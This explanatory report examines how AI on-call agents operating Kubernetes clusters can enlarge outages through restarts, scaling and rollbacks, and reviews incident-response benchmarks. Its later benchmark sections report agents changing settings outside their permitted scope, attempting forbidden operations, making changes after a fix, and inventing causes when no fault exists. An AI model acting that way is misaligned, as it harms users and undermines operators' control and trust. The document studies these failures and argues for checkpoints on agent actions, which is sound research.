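Suppose six copies of a payment service are running at the autoscaler's target of 60% processor use. The agent expects more traffic and raises the count to twelve. The same work now spreads over twice as many copies, so average use falls to 30%. The autoscaler's formula gives 12 × 30/60, or six copies, so the autoscaler removes the six that the agent added.

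This may not happen at once, because when the autoscaler scales down, it uses the highest count it has calculated over the past five minutes, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The agent might check the service after three minutes, find twelve healthy copies, and close the incident shortly before the autoscaler removes half of them. The autoscaler has no such waiting period for scaling up, so it can reverse a cut to three copies much sooner. To make a higher count last, the agent has to raise the autoscaler's minimum, and someone has to lower it afterwards.

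The exception is when an agent sets the number of copies to zero, because the autoscaler then stops adjusting the service until someone sets a higher number. Kubernetes provides this as a simple maintenance mode, but if an agent scales a service to zero to restart it and doesn't scale it back up, the autoscaler won't correct the mistake. Kubernetes doesn't hold incoming requests for a service without ready pods, so customers' payments would fail until the service was running again.

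This remains true in version 1.37, in which an autoscaler can reduce a service to zero and bring it back, using a signal such as queue length. The autoscaler marks each service it scales to zero (Kubernetes, 2026). If a service is at zero without that mark, the autoscaler treats it as deliberately paused by an operator and leaves it at zero.

Deployment tools can also undo the agent's changes. Many teams keep their configuration files in Git, a system that records every version of a file, and use a tool to apply those files to the cluster. Some tools do this at each release, while others continuously compare the cluster with the files. If the files specify six copies of a service, the tool will return it to six whenever it applies them, even if the agent or autoscaler has set a different number. The tool can undo a rollback in the same way. If the agent has rolled back to release 41 but the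 files still name release 42, the memory leak will return the next time the tool applies them.

A lasting rollback therefore needs a change to the files as well, like the correction that a coding agent drafted in Microsoft's demonstration.

Controllers that manage a single product can interfere in the same way:

- One such controller removed the restart timestamp as soon as kubectl had written it, which stopped the rolling restart partway, according to Grafana Agent's *Managed workloads are not compatible with kubectl rollout restart*, a bug report.
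- Another restored the number of copies after engineers had set it to zero for a backup. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* records the fix, which makes the controller leave a manual zero in place.

In both cases the API server had accepted the original request, so an agent that didn't check again would have had no sign that its change was gone.

Teams can avoid the conflict over the number of pods by leaving that number out of their files when an autoscaler controls it. Kubernetes recommends this but warns that when a team deletes the number from an existing file and applies the file, the count can fall back to the default of one, and all but one of the pods begin to shut down. To prevent this, the team has to remove the number from a separate record in the cluster first. An agent tidying up the configuration after an incident could easily miss that step.

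### What a rollback doesn't restore

A rollback restores only a Deployment's Pod template, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so the number of copies and the update strategy don't change. Anything stored outside the Deployment also keeps its current state.

External configuration is the simplest example of something a rollback does not revert. If the engineer who shipped release 42 also changed a setting in a ConfigMap, release 41 will start with the new setting. If that setting caused the fault, the rollback will replace every pod without fixing it. Worse, release 41 may not support a setting written for release 42.

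A database schema, the structure of a database's tables, causes a similar problem. Suppose release 42 renamed a column from "amount" to "total" when it first started. The rollback brings back code that uses "amount", so every payment fails. This is worse than the memory leak, which let the service work for a few hours at a time. Teams can avoid the problem by making each schema change work with both the old and new releases. Rolling updates already require this, because both releases run at once. But an agent can't assume that the team did this, and it can't check this in the Deployment.

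A rollback doesn't undo changes that the faulty release has already made to data. If release 42 charged some customers twice, rolling back to release 41 won't refund them. If release 42 stored payments in a new format, release 41 may be unable to read them. In both cases the rollback prevents further damage, but someone has to repair the records separately.

A rollback can also remove changes that the team wanted to keep. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. A pull request is a proposed code change that a team reviews and merges. When developers merge dozens of changes in quick succession, the last version that worked may be many changes old. Rolling back to that version removes the fault, but also every bug fix and security patch merged since.

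If the shop's memory leak had gone unnoticed until release 45, and release 44 had fixed a security hole that let attackers read card numbers, rolling back to release 41 would make payments fast again but also reopen the hole. An agent that judged success only by payment speed would record the rollback as a complete recovery.

Google expects this to become more common as AI writes more code. Its engineers are planning for up to four times as many changes, so more changes would ship between a fault and its discovery. The paper recommends smaller interventions. One is a feature flag, a setting that turns off a single piece of code while the rest of the release keeps running. Another is to fix forward, which means deploying a patch for the fault instead of returning to an old release. AI would write the patch.

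A feature flag helps only if a developer built one around the faulty code before the incident. A new patch has never run in production, whereas release 41, which the rollback would restore, served customers until the previous evening. Rolling back still looks safer when the fault is in the newest release and nothing important has been added since the last good one. The case for fixing forward gets stronger with each change that the rollback would remove.

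### The five actions compared

The limits below are those of a standard Deployment, before an operator adds any rules for agents.

| Action | What it changes | What bounds it | How to reverse it | What cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a pod | One running pod; the Deployment stays the same | No limit on how many pods go at once; a disruption budget doesn't apply | No step needed, since the controller creates a replacement | Loss of data in memory, unfinished requests and evidence |
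| Rolling restart | A timestamp in the Pod template, then every pod | The rolling-update limits: for 10 copies, at least 8 available and at most 13 existing, not counting pods that are shutting down; no such protection under Recreate | Undoing it only replaces the pods again | The same losses in every pod |
| Change the number of copies | The stated count | Free space on the nodes when scaling up; no availability limit when scaling down | Set the previous number, if the agent recorded it | Loss of data in memory and unfinished requests in the pods removed |
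| Undo a rollout | The Pod template, then every pod | The rolling-update limits and the revisions still in the history | Return to the newer revision | Data that either release wrote, and any harm while later fixes were missing |
| Drain a node | Closes the node to new pods and evicts most of those on it | Disruption budgets, where they exist, and space on other nodes for replacements | Reopen the node; pods that moved stay where they are | Loss of temporary files on the node and data in the evicted pods' memory |

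## How can a sensible-looking action cause a larger outage?

Restarting or scaling a service can make an outage larger if the service has little spare capacity or shares a limited resource, such as a database, with other services. Programs usually retry failed requests, and these retries can keep a service overloaded even after all its pods are back.

### Deleting four pods out of ten

During the shop's sale, ten payment pods can each handle up to 100 requests a second. Customers send 750 a second, so a quarter of the capacity is spare. An agent finds that four pods have almost run out of memory and deletes them all at once so that new ones replace them. This looks sensible because those four pods would soon have failed anyway.

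Until the replacements are ready, the other six pods can handle only 600 requests a second, and the queue grows by 150 a second. Suppose the checkout service, which sends these requests, times out after two seconds. Eight seconds after the deletion, 1,200 requests are waiting, which is two seconds of work for six pods. From then on, every answer arrives too late. The pods can't detect the timeouts, so they keep working on requests that have already expired.

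The checkout service tries each request up to three times. If every attempt fails, the load triples:

$$750 \times 3 = 2{,}250 \text{ requests a second}$$

| Moment | Capacity per second | Load per second | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 1,000 | 750 | Empty |
| Just after the deletion | 600 | 750 | Grows by 150 a second |
| Ten pods running again, with retries | 1,000 | 2,250 | Grows by 1,250 a second |

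The replacement pods bring capacity back to 1,000, which was plenty before the deletion but is now less than half the load. The queue keeps growing, so answers keep arriving late, and each late answer triggers another retry. All ten pods are fully busy, yet almost no payments go through. This extra load from repeated requests is called a retry storm.

The figure of 2,250 is the worst case, since any request that succeeds on the first attempt needs no retry. The outcome also depends on how fast the new pods start. If they were ready after five seconds, 750 requests would be waiting, and the ten pods would clear the queue in three more seconds, soon enough to answer every request in time. If they took thirty seconds, retry traffic would already have reached its maximum. The same deletion could therefore pass unnoticed or stop the sale, and the agent may not know how long a payment pod takes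 to start.

A rolling restart under the default limits would have kept eight pods running. Their capacity of 800 would have been just enough.

Some services have so little spare capacity that a routine update can overload them. In its August availability report, GitHub (2026) describes an update that its engineers deployed on 6 August 2026 to a service behind GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for developers. Replacing the pods briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic moved to the other sites and overloaded them too. The engineers rolled back the update, which didn't fix the problem but confirmed that the new code wasn't at fault. They spent about two hours adding capacity and holding back incoming work, and then had to fix a bug that made machines retry jobs that were no longer valid. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

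### Metastable failure

The payment service's overload is a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for failures that are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Here the trigger is the loss of four pods, and the retries are the "sustaining effect" that keeps the service overloaded.

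Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which this can't happen:

$$\text{safe load} = \frac{\text{normal capacity}}{\text{largest growth in load} \times \text{largest loss of capacity}}$$

The first term in the denominator is the most that retries can multiply the load, which is 3 when each request gets up to three attempts. The second is the factor by which overload reduces each pod's capacity. If overload doesn't slow the pods, the second term is 1, and the safe load is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. But release 42 stalls when it runs short of memory. If a long queue made that worse and halved each pod's capacity, the second term would be 2 and the safe load would fall to about 167 requests a second.

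At 750 requests a second, the payment service is in what Huang and colleagues call a vulnerable state. It works normally and can absorb a short overload, but a longer one may leave it stuck. Operators accept this risk because avoiding it is expensive. The shop would have to run 23 pods instead of ten to be safe at that rate.

Once the service is stuck, the shop has three ways to free it:

- **Turn requests away.** The shop could cut customer requests from 750 to below 333 a second until the queue clears, then let customers back in gradually.
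- **Add capacity.** The service would need more than 2,250 requests a second of capacity, which means at least 23 working pods.
- **Stop the retries.** Cutting three attempts to two isn't enough, because 1,500 requests a second still exceeds 1,000. With a single attempt, the load falls back to 750 and the ten pods can catch up.

None of these removes the trigger, which is already gone. Huang and colleagues observe that engineers often fix the trigger first because they mistake it for the root cause. An agent could easily do the same. It would find ten running pods, a recent release with a known memory fault, and very slow payments, and might roll back to release 41. The retries would overload release 41 just as badly, and the rollback could temporarily take two of the ten pods out of service.

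Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21, to which they added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers turned away or slowed down work in more than half. Where the duration was known, outages most often lasted four to ten hours. One case, at a user of the Cassandra database, began with a rolling restart for maintenance, much like the example here. The pattern occurred at both large and small companies, and in at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade. The sample can't show how often restarts lead to metastable failure, because companies mostly publish reports on serious outages and the researchers had to judge many cases from brief descriptions.

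Other researchers accept the pattern but question parts of the account. Brooker (2021) argues that the 2021 paper overstates how new the idea is, since specialists in control systems and health care have long known of similar problems. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that overload is only a symptom. In their simulation, a server that can handle 35 requests per step receives 30, and clients repeat unanswered requests every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge in traffic, but after a large one its backlog grows without end.

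Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to the order in which the server handles requests. It spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered while new requests wait. They found that giving first attempts a separate priority queue could remove the failure without rejecting any requests. That would be a better design for the payment service, but an on-call agent usually can't redesign a queue during an outage.

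### When adding pods does the harm

Adding pods looks safer than deleting them because it takes nothing away from customers. But the new pods may need something that doesn't grow with them. Suppose each payment pod opens 20 database connections when it starts, and the database accepts 500 connections in total. Ten pods use 200. An agent notices slow payments and raises the number of pods to 40:

$$40 \times 20 = 800 > 500$$

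Even if no other service uses the database, only 25 pods can connect. The readiness check determines what happens to the other 15. If it tests the database connection, Kubernetes sends them no traffic, and the agent gets 15 extra working pods instead of 30. If it doesn't, those 15 pods may receive more than a third of all payments and fail to process any of them.

Other services can also fail. If a refund service restarts after the payment pods have taken all the connections, it can't get any back. Its alert would show a refund failure but might not include anything about payments or scaling, so whoever investigates would have to find the link to them.

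The result is worst when the database was already causing the slow payments. Twenty-five pods can send the database more queries at once than ten could, so it slows down further. If the agent treats slow payments as a sign of too few pods, it will add even more pods.

Sentry's *How one quadratic webhook handler pinned our autoscaler at its ceiling* describes a similar loop. The service normally ran about 32 pods, but the autoscaler raised it to the maximum of 256 and kept it there for hours, although outside traffic had only doubled. One of the autoscaler's signals measured how busy the busiest servers were. Adding pods didn't make those servers less busy, so the autoscaler kept trying to add more, even though the average pod did very little. The original cause was three bugs that could turn one incoming message into millions of internal requests.

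A planned scale-up can also trigger a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues report that a scale-up at AWS in December 2021 set off a hidden software bug that overloaded the network. Connections timed out, programs retried them, and the retries caused more timeouts. The outage lasted more than nine hours.

The connection limit also makes the retry storm harder to end. The shop needs at least 23 pods to handle 2,250 requests a second, but the database has enough connections for only 25. If an agent doubled the ten pods to 20, the shop would still have too few, and doubling again to 40 would exhaust the connections.

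### Empty caches and lost evidence

A restarted pod may run normally and still put more load on the database than the pod it replaced, because restarting a pod empties any cache it keeps in memory. Many services keep recent answers in a cache so that they don't have to query the database every time.

Suppose the payment pods' caches answer 90% of requests, and the database can handle 300 queries a second. At 750 requests a second, only 75 normally reach the database. When a pod restarts with an empty cache, all of its 75 requests a second reach the database instead of 7.5:

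$$\text{queries per second} = 75 + 67.5 \times \text{number of pods with empty caches}$$

The database can handle the load when three caches are empty, about 278 queries a second, but not the 345 it receives when four are empty. Deleting four pods could therefore overload the database even if the replacements started instantly and no retry storm developed.

This overload can also sustain itself. Huang and colleagues describe how an overloaded database stops answering in time, so the service never gets the answers it needs to refill its cache. A rolling restart doesn't reliably prevent this, because a pod may pass its readiness check long before its cache is full. The restart could get through all ten pods while their caches were still nearly empty.

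Restarting a pod also destroys the evidence in its memory, and in a metastable failure the remaining evidence can be misleading. Twenty minutes after the deletion, all ten payment pods are running and 2,250 requests a second are arriving. Unless the monitoring separates first attempts from retries, this traffic looks like a rush of customers. An agent or engineer who starts investigating then has little reason to suspect a deletion that Kubernetes has already repaired.

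### GitHub's autoscaler and the retry storm

GitHub's outage on 17 August 2026 began when an autoscaler failed to add capacity, according to the company's incident report (GitHub, 2026). Traffic at GitHub's Central US data centre had reached a new peak, and a sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network traffic, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaling policy measured the load on the service but not on the sidecar, so the sidecar didn't scale up.

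The overload spread to four load-balancer machines, and people and programs across GitHub had trouble logging in. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed. Automatic retries inside GitHub's systems added to the load.

Engineers moved some of the failing traffic to Northern Virginia, where GitHub says the requests succeeded. But a retry storm developed there too. Slow responses from one internal service exposed a bug that could make the code editor VS Code send many extra requests after a single failure. Requests for credentials to use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000.

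GitHub doesn't say whether the traffic shift helped cause that second storm, and the order of events doesn't prove that it did. But an agent that checked only whether the moved requests succeeded could have reported that the shift worked while Copilot users still couldn't log in.

The recovery fits the theory of metastable failure. Most services recovered at once when engineers paused the load-balancing program on all four overloaded machines. To stop the Copilot storm, they reduced retries, refused incoming requests for credentials, then gradually let the traffic back in. That service took until 21:02 UTC to recover fully, almost four and a half hours after most of the others.

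*GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two views of what went wrong. GitHub's Vlad Fedorov described the outage as a failure to add capacity before demand grew. Monthly commits, or saved code changes, had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload, replied that no system has infinite capacity. He thought the real fault was that GitHub's system collapsed instead of rejecting its least important traffic. The payment example supports both views, since either 23 pods or a ban on retries would have prevented the retry storm, though the ban would have been much cheaper.

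In *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, Hochstein (2026) warns against blaming the autoscaling policy alone. Large systems always contain many such defects and still work most of the time, so an explanation also has to cover how the parts affected one another. Hochstein adds that processor use, a common autoscaling signal, can stay low even when a service is full, because its programs are waiting for slow responses from elsewhere. An agent that checks processor use before restarting pods could wrongly conclude that the service has spare capacity.

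### The race between AWS's DNS programs

In October 2025, two copies of the same AWS program caused an outage although each was doing a routine job. The program, called the Enactor, updated the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS records translate a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that another program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these records. Three copies of the Enactor applied the plans independently, so that the failure of one copy wouldn't stop the updates.

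With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A confirmed that plan 10 was newer than the last plan applied and began to apply it. Unusually long delays then held it up.
2. The Planner produced many more plans, and Enactor B quickly applied plan 60.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 60 with plan 10. Its earlier check was out of date by then, and it didn't check again.
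4. Enactor B cleaned up old plans and deleted plan 10, which was now in use. The main address no longer pointed to any machines.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programs in the region couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB through its main address from 11:48 p.m. until engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m. The whole disruption lasted until the following afternoon, partly because the recovery set off another failure. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the short-lived records that let it start new virtual machines on those servers. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that they expired before it could finish, so it put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it is the same kind of loop as the payment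 queue.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After several other attempts, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. A restart can be the right response to a metastable failure when the work it discards is useless. Restarting the payment pods without limiting requests would probably not work, because retries could refill the queue within seconds.

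### Reddit's autoscaler

On 11 August 2016, Reddit's autoscaler shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in a university's incident database, describes what happened, quoting Reddit's own post-mortem. Engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, which stored the server health information that the autoscaler relied on, so they turned the autoscaler off first. A package manager, which installs software and maintains its settings, detected the manual change and turned the autoscaler back on.

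The autoscaler then read the partly moved data and shut down servers that ran the website and others that held its caches. Reddit was down for an hour and a half, then slow for about as long while the caches refilled. The Register (2016) reported that the package manager had switched ZooKeeper itself back on, but according to the passage from Reddit's post-mortem, it was the autoscaler that shut down the servers.

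The engineers had taken the right precaution, but the package manager treated it as an error. A deployment tool can similarly overwrite an on-call agent's correct rollback.

### Do these failures justify a checkpoint?

The argument for a checkpoint on an agent's actions has four premises:

- The agent sees only part of the system.
- It can act faster than the effects of its actions appear.
- It may mistake those effects for new faults.
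- It can repeat the same error across many clusters.

If all four premises are true, an agent can keep making an outage worse without finding any reason to stop, so it needs a checkpoint before each change. Most of the premises also apply to scripts, and some apply to engineers.

An action can look sensible to an agent or person who sees only part of the system. The agent in the payment example checked memory but not spare capacity, and the people who wrote GitHub's autoscaling policy overlooked the sidecar. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. Two programs then acted without each other's information. One put the server to sleep to cool it, and the other took it for idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

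An agent may read far more logs than an engineer could, but the engineer may know things that no log records, such as that a colleague is moving a database that afternoon. A checkpoint makes up for the agent's partial view only if the checker has information the agent lacked. A program that compared the remaining capacity of 600 with the load of 750 would have blocked the deletion, but an engineer who saw only the four memory graphs might well have approved it.

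**Acting before the effects appear.** Suppose the agent is more careful and deletes the four pods one at a time, checking for errors ten seconds after each deletion. The replacements take a minute to start. After the third deletion, seven pods can handle 700 requests a second, and the queue grows by only 50 a second. Answers don't start arriving late for another 28 seconds, so the agent finds no errors after ten seconds and deletes the fourth pod.

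Scripts and controllers have the same weakness, and Reddit's autoscaler finished its work before anyone could have intervened. Working slowly partly protects engineers, since they might take more than half a minute anyway to type each command and study the graphs. This is at least as strong a reason for a longer wait between actions as it is for requiring a person's approval.

**An agent can mistake the effects of its own actions for new faults.** Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a case from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep enough servers active. After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and stopped sending the regular signals that showed they were running. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke idle servers to replace them. Servers went to sleep almost at once but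 took much longer to wake. By the time the new servers were awake, the old ones were asleep, so the new ones became overloaded and the cycle began again. It continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

The researchers designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake:

$$\text{delay before sleep} > \text{time to wake a server} + \text{time allowed for a sign of life}$$

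If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the manager allows 10 seconds for a sign of life, it must wait more than 70 seconds before putting a server to sleep. This wait provably stops the cycle, assuming that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The payment agent should likewise have added four pods and waited for them to work before deleting the old ones.

During AWS's 2025 outage, health checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready, so the results alternated between failing and passing. The changing results overloaded the checking system, which then took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the automatic response to failed checks.

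People also cause new faults while repairing old ones. GitHub (2026) reports that repair work after an incident on 5 May 2026 introduced the configuration problem that triggered another incident the next day. An AI agent could do better here than a simple controller, because it can record its own actions and check new symptoms against that record. But the record doesn't help if a second agent handles the next alert without seeing it, or if the symptoms come from another program's changes.

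An agent that runs in fifty clusters may make the same mistake in all of them, because every copy uses the same model and instructions. An engineer who deletes pods by hand usually works on one cluster at a time. Having a second copy of the agent check the first may not help much, since it is likely to make the same error. Scripts carry this risk too, as do engineers who send one configuration to every cluster. After the DNS failure, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, although the outage had affected only one region.

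A single error can also spread through a system. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* identifies overload as the most common cause of failures that spread from one part of a system to another. Suppose the shop has three clusters, each with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 750. If an agent shuts one down and its traffic splits evenly between the other two, each receives 1,125 requests a second, which is more than it can handle.

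The four premises therefore support controls on anyone or anything that can change a live system. According to its June report (GitHub, 2026), GitHub now requires its engineers to get a second person's confirmation before they work directly on production systems or change them through chat commands. AI agents add risk because they can both choose an action that nobody reviewed and carry it out as fast as a script. Engineers can review a script before it runs, and a person usually works slowly enough for a colleague to step in.

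The three outages only partly support the argument. A checkpoint on shutting down many servers at once would probably have prevented Reddit's outage. It couldn't have prevented the start of GitHub's, because the autoscaler failed to act. At AWS, a person asked to approve each DNS update would have seen only routine requests, and far too many to examine. A simple rule against leaving DynamoDB's main address without any machines could have caught the error.

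AWS ran a check before the update, but so early that the system changed before the update took effect. The same could happen to an engineer who approves a deletion at 12:00 based on spare capacity measured at 11:55. If traffic has risen in those five minutes, the deletion may no longer be safe. The check, whether done by a person or by software, needs current measurements, and the agent has to act before they go out of date.

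## How often do agents find the right cause and choose the right action?

On tests that present one incident at a time, the best agents of 2026 find the cause in about 70% of attempts and repair the service in about 65% to 80%. They do much worse when faults overlap or when the cause lies below the application, such as in a failing disk. Even the good scores overstate how well agents perform, because most tests don't check whether the agent changed things it should have left alone.

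### How researchers break a cluster and score the repair

A benchmark is a set of test problems with known answers. To test an on-call agent, researchers run an application in a test cluster, send it artificial customer traffic, and then break something. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 problems of this kind. One of them works like this:

1. The benchmark software starts a sample social network on Kubernetes and sends it requests.
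2. It gives one service the wrong network port, so users' requests fail.
3. In the harder version, it also adds noise, which means brief disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault, such as an unrelated pod restarting.
4. The agent reads logs, measurements and records of individual requests, then submits a written diagnosis.
5. The agent changes the cluster until it considers the service repaired, then submits again.

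The diagnosis and the repair are scored separately. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent named the right component, described the fault accurately and judged its extent correctly. The agent needs seven-ninths of the marks to pass. A human expert who marked 100 of the same diagnoses agreed with the model on 95. For the repair, a program checks whether the planted fault is gone from the live system and the service is healthy again.

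Some benchmarks also score detection, which means noticing that something is wrong. AIOpsLab, an older benchmark, has separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a fault. On the night of release 42, an agent would detect the fault by noticing the slow payments, diagnose it by blaming the cache in the new release, and mitigate it by rolling back. Clark and colleagues object to testing these steps in isolation because early evidence and actions affect later ones in a real incident.

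Benchmark results also depend on how researchers create the faults. MicroRemed, another benchmark, creates all its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms directly by killing pods or dropping network traffic. Clark and colleagues point out that the only real fix for such a symptom is to stop the tool. An agent that does well on MicroRemed may still be unable to fix a wrong port or a memory leak.

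### The scores, and what counts as a failure

Agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in the original ITBench, a set of IT problems developed by IBM (Jha, *ITBench*, 2025). *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) uses the same underlying data to test diagnosis alone, and leading models still scored below 50% when it came out in May.

The highest AIOpsLab figure needs some care. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, report that their agent solved 66.3% of 86 tasks, against 41.9% for the previous best. But the agent had five tries at each task, and one success was enough. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeded in only 20% of single tries would reach about the same figure:

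$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

An on-call agent can't count on five tries at a live outage, because each failed attempt may change the system. Yang and colleagues also report single-try results on 63 tasks held out of training. A small model they trained for the work solved 42.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%, a difference of one task.

ORCA-bench tests whether a model can recognize when there is no fault. It has 1,079 tasks based on recorded data, and 195 of them contain no fault. The weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own benchmark covers only 20 problems but has stricter rules for repairs. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests continuous work, with new faults arriving before the agent has dealt with the old ones.

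| Benchmark | Task | Models | Best score | Does harm to other services count as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Find the faulty component in 59 recorded incidents | Frontier models of May 2026 | Below 50% | The agent makes no repair |
| AIOpsLab | Detect, locate, explain or repair a fault | A trained 14-billion-parameter model; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% in one try; 66.3% for the AOI agent with five tries | Only if a service is down at the end |
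| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a live system | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Diagnosis 72.6%, repair 78.5%, both in the same run 60.7% | Only if the system is unhealthy at the end |
| Incident-Arena | Repair a live application | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.3% | Yes, and so does any change outside the permitted scope |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 points out of 100 | Reported separately; only attempts at forbidden operations reduce the score |

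Fu and colleagues found no check for collateral damage in the ITBench, AIOpsLab or SREGym benchmarks. An agent could restart three healthy services before fixing the faulty one and still get full marks, as long as everything was running at the end. In an online shop, those restarts might empty caches or drop payments.

### The right repair after a wrong diagnosis

Agents in SREGym often repaired a fault that they had misdiagnosed. The agents here are Stratus, a research system for operations work, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The figures are for runs without noise:

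| Agent and model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% |

Clark and colleagues found two explanations for how agents can fix a fault they have misdiagnosed. An agent may recognize a familiar symptom and apply the usual remedy, which works even though the agent hasn't understood why. It may also keep trying repairs until one works. The agent Stratus averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one.

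That persistence raises the score in a test cluster, which has no real customers. In production, every extra attempt is another change to a service that is already failing. A repair made without a correct diagnosis may also not last. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a simple program that keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. The restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place, as they would with release 42.

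A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable action. Fu and colleagues cite a test called R2Act, in which models chose an invalid recovery action for between 39.5% and 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Tian and colleagues describe a case in which a Deployment specified an image that didn't exist and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a third that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then rolled back, but too late for the repair to count. Another agent, facing the same type of fault in a different application, rolled back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

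Noise from unrelated disturbances in the cluster mostly affects diagnosis. It lowered Claude Code's diagnosis score from 72.6% to 62.6% but hardly changed its repair score. All the agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the fault they were looking for. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating. Google's engineers warn of the same habit in people woken by a familiar alert.

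### Faults that agents rarely understand

The overall SREGym scores don't show how much results differed by type of fault. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs on problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, but in 28.2% of runs on 13 problems with new kinds of failure. Codex did so in 57.8% of runs on the older problems and 15.4% on the new ones.

Some of these new problems are metastable failures, like the retry storm in the payment service. To create one, the researchers set a hotel booking application to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloaded the processors. The requests timed out together, the retries began, and the application stayed overloaded even after the processors had recovered.

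In the metastable problems, bad retry settings and a shortage of resources together kept the failure going. The agents usually found the settings, which are visible in the configuration, but no agent identified both factors on any of these problems. Codex once found the shortage but dismissed the settings as a consequence of it. An agent that identifies only one factor might add pods when it should stop the retries, or the other way round.

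Hardware faults were even harder to diagnose. When a disk occasionally returned read errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. An agent that makes this mistake may well restart or roll back a working program while the machine keeps failing.

### When an unnecessary change fails the test

Incident-Arena comes closest to testing whether an agent would be safe to leave alone. Its problems run on an online shop system, a business administration program and a 47-pod imitation of the workplace chat service Slack. After the agent reports that it has finished, the benchmark sends new traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. The agent also fails if it damaged protected data or changed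 a setting outside the task's scope.

Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 64.3%, at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, but 20 problems are too few to rank the two models.

In 448 trials, or about 15%, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. The researchers could identify the setting in 439 of these trials, and in 261 of those it belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Not every such change would cause an outage, but most other benchmarks wouldn't have recorded it.

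The agents usually found the repair. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 trials they carried out every action in the reference solution. But 672 of those trials failed. About half failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a queue was still draining. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after it had fixed the fault. In 38 trials, the agent set the limit on database connections correctly but then raised it too far, which can take connections away from other services, as in the payment example.

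Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, which could be chance, and made each trial cost 2.3 times as much. Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that continued longer, even on the same problem. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents need to check the service under load and then leave a working repair alone.

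Tian and colleagues tested whether users would have been better off without the agent. They ran the same application through the same sequence of faults with no intervention, then compared the number of slow or failed requests. One agent using Kimi K2.5 caused about 50% more slow or failed requests than doing nothing. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced them by about 23%. A set of fixed rules without a language model also made things worse, increasing them by 11%.

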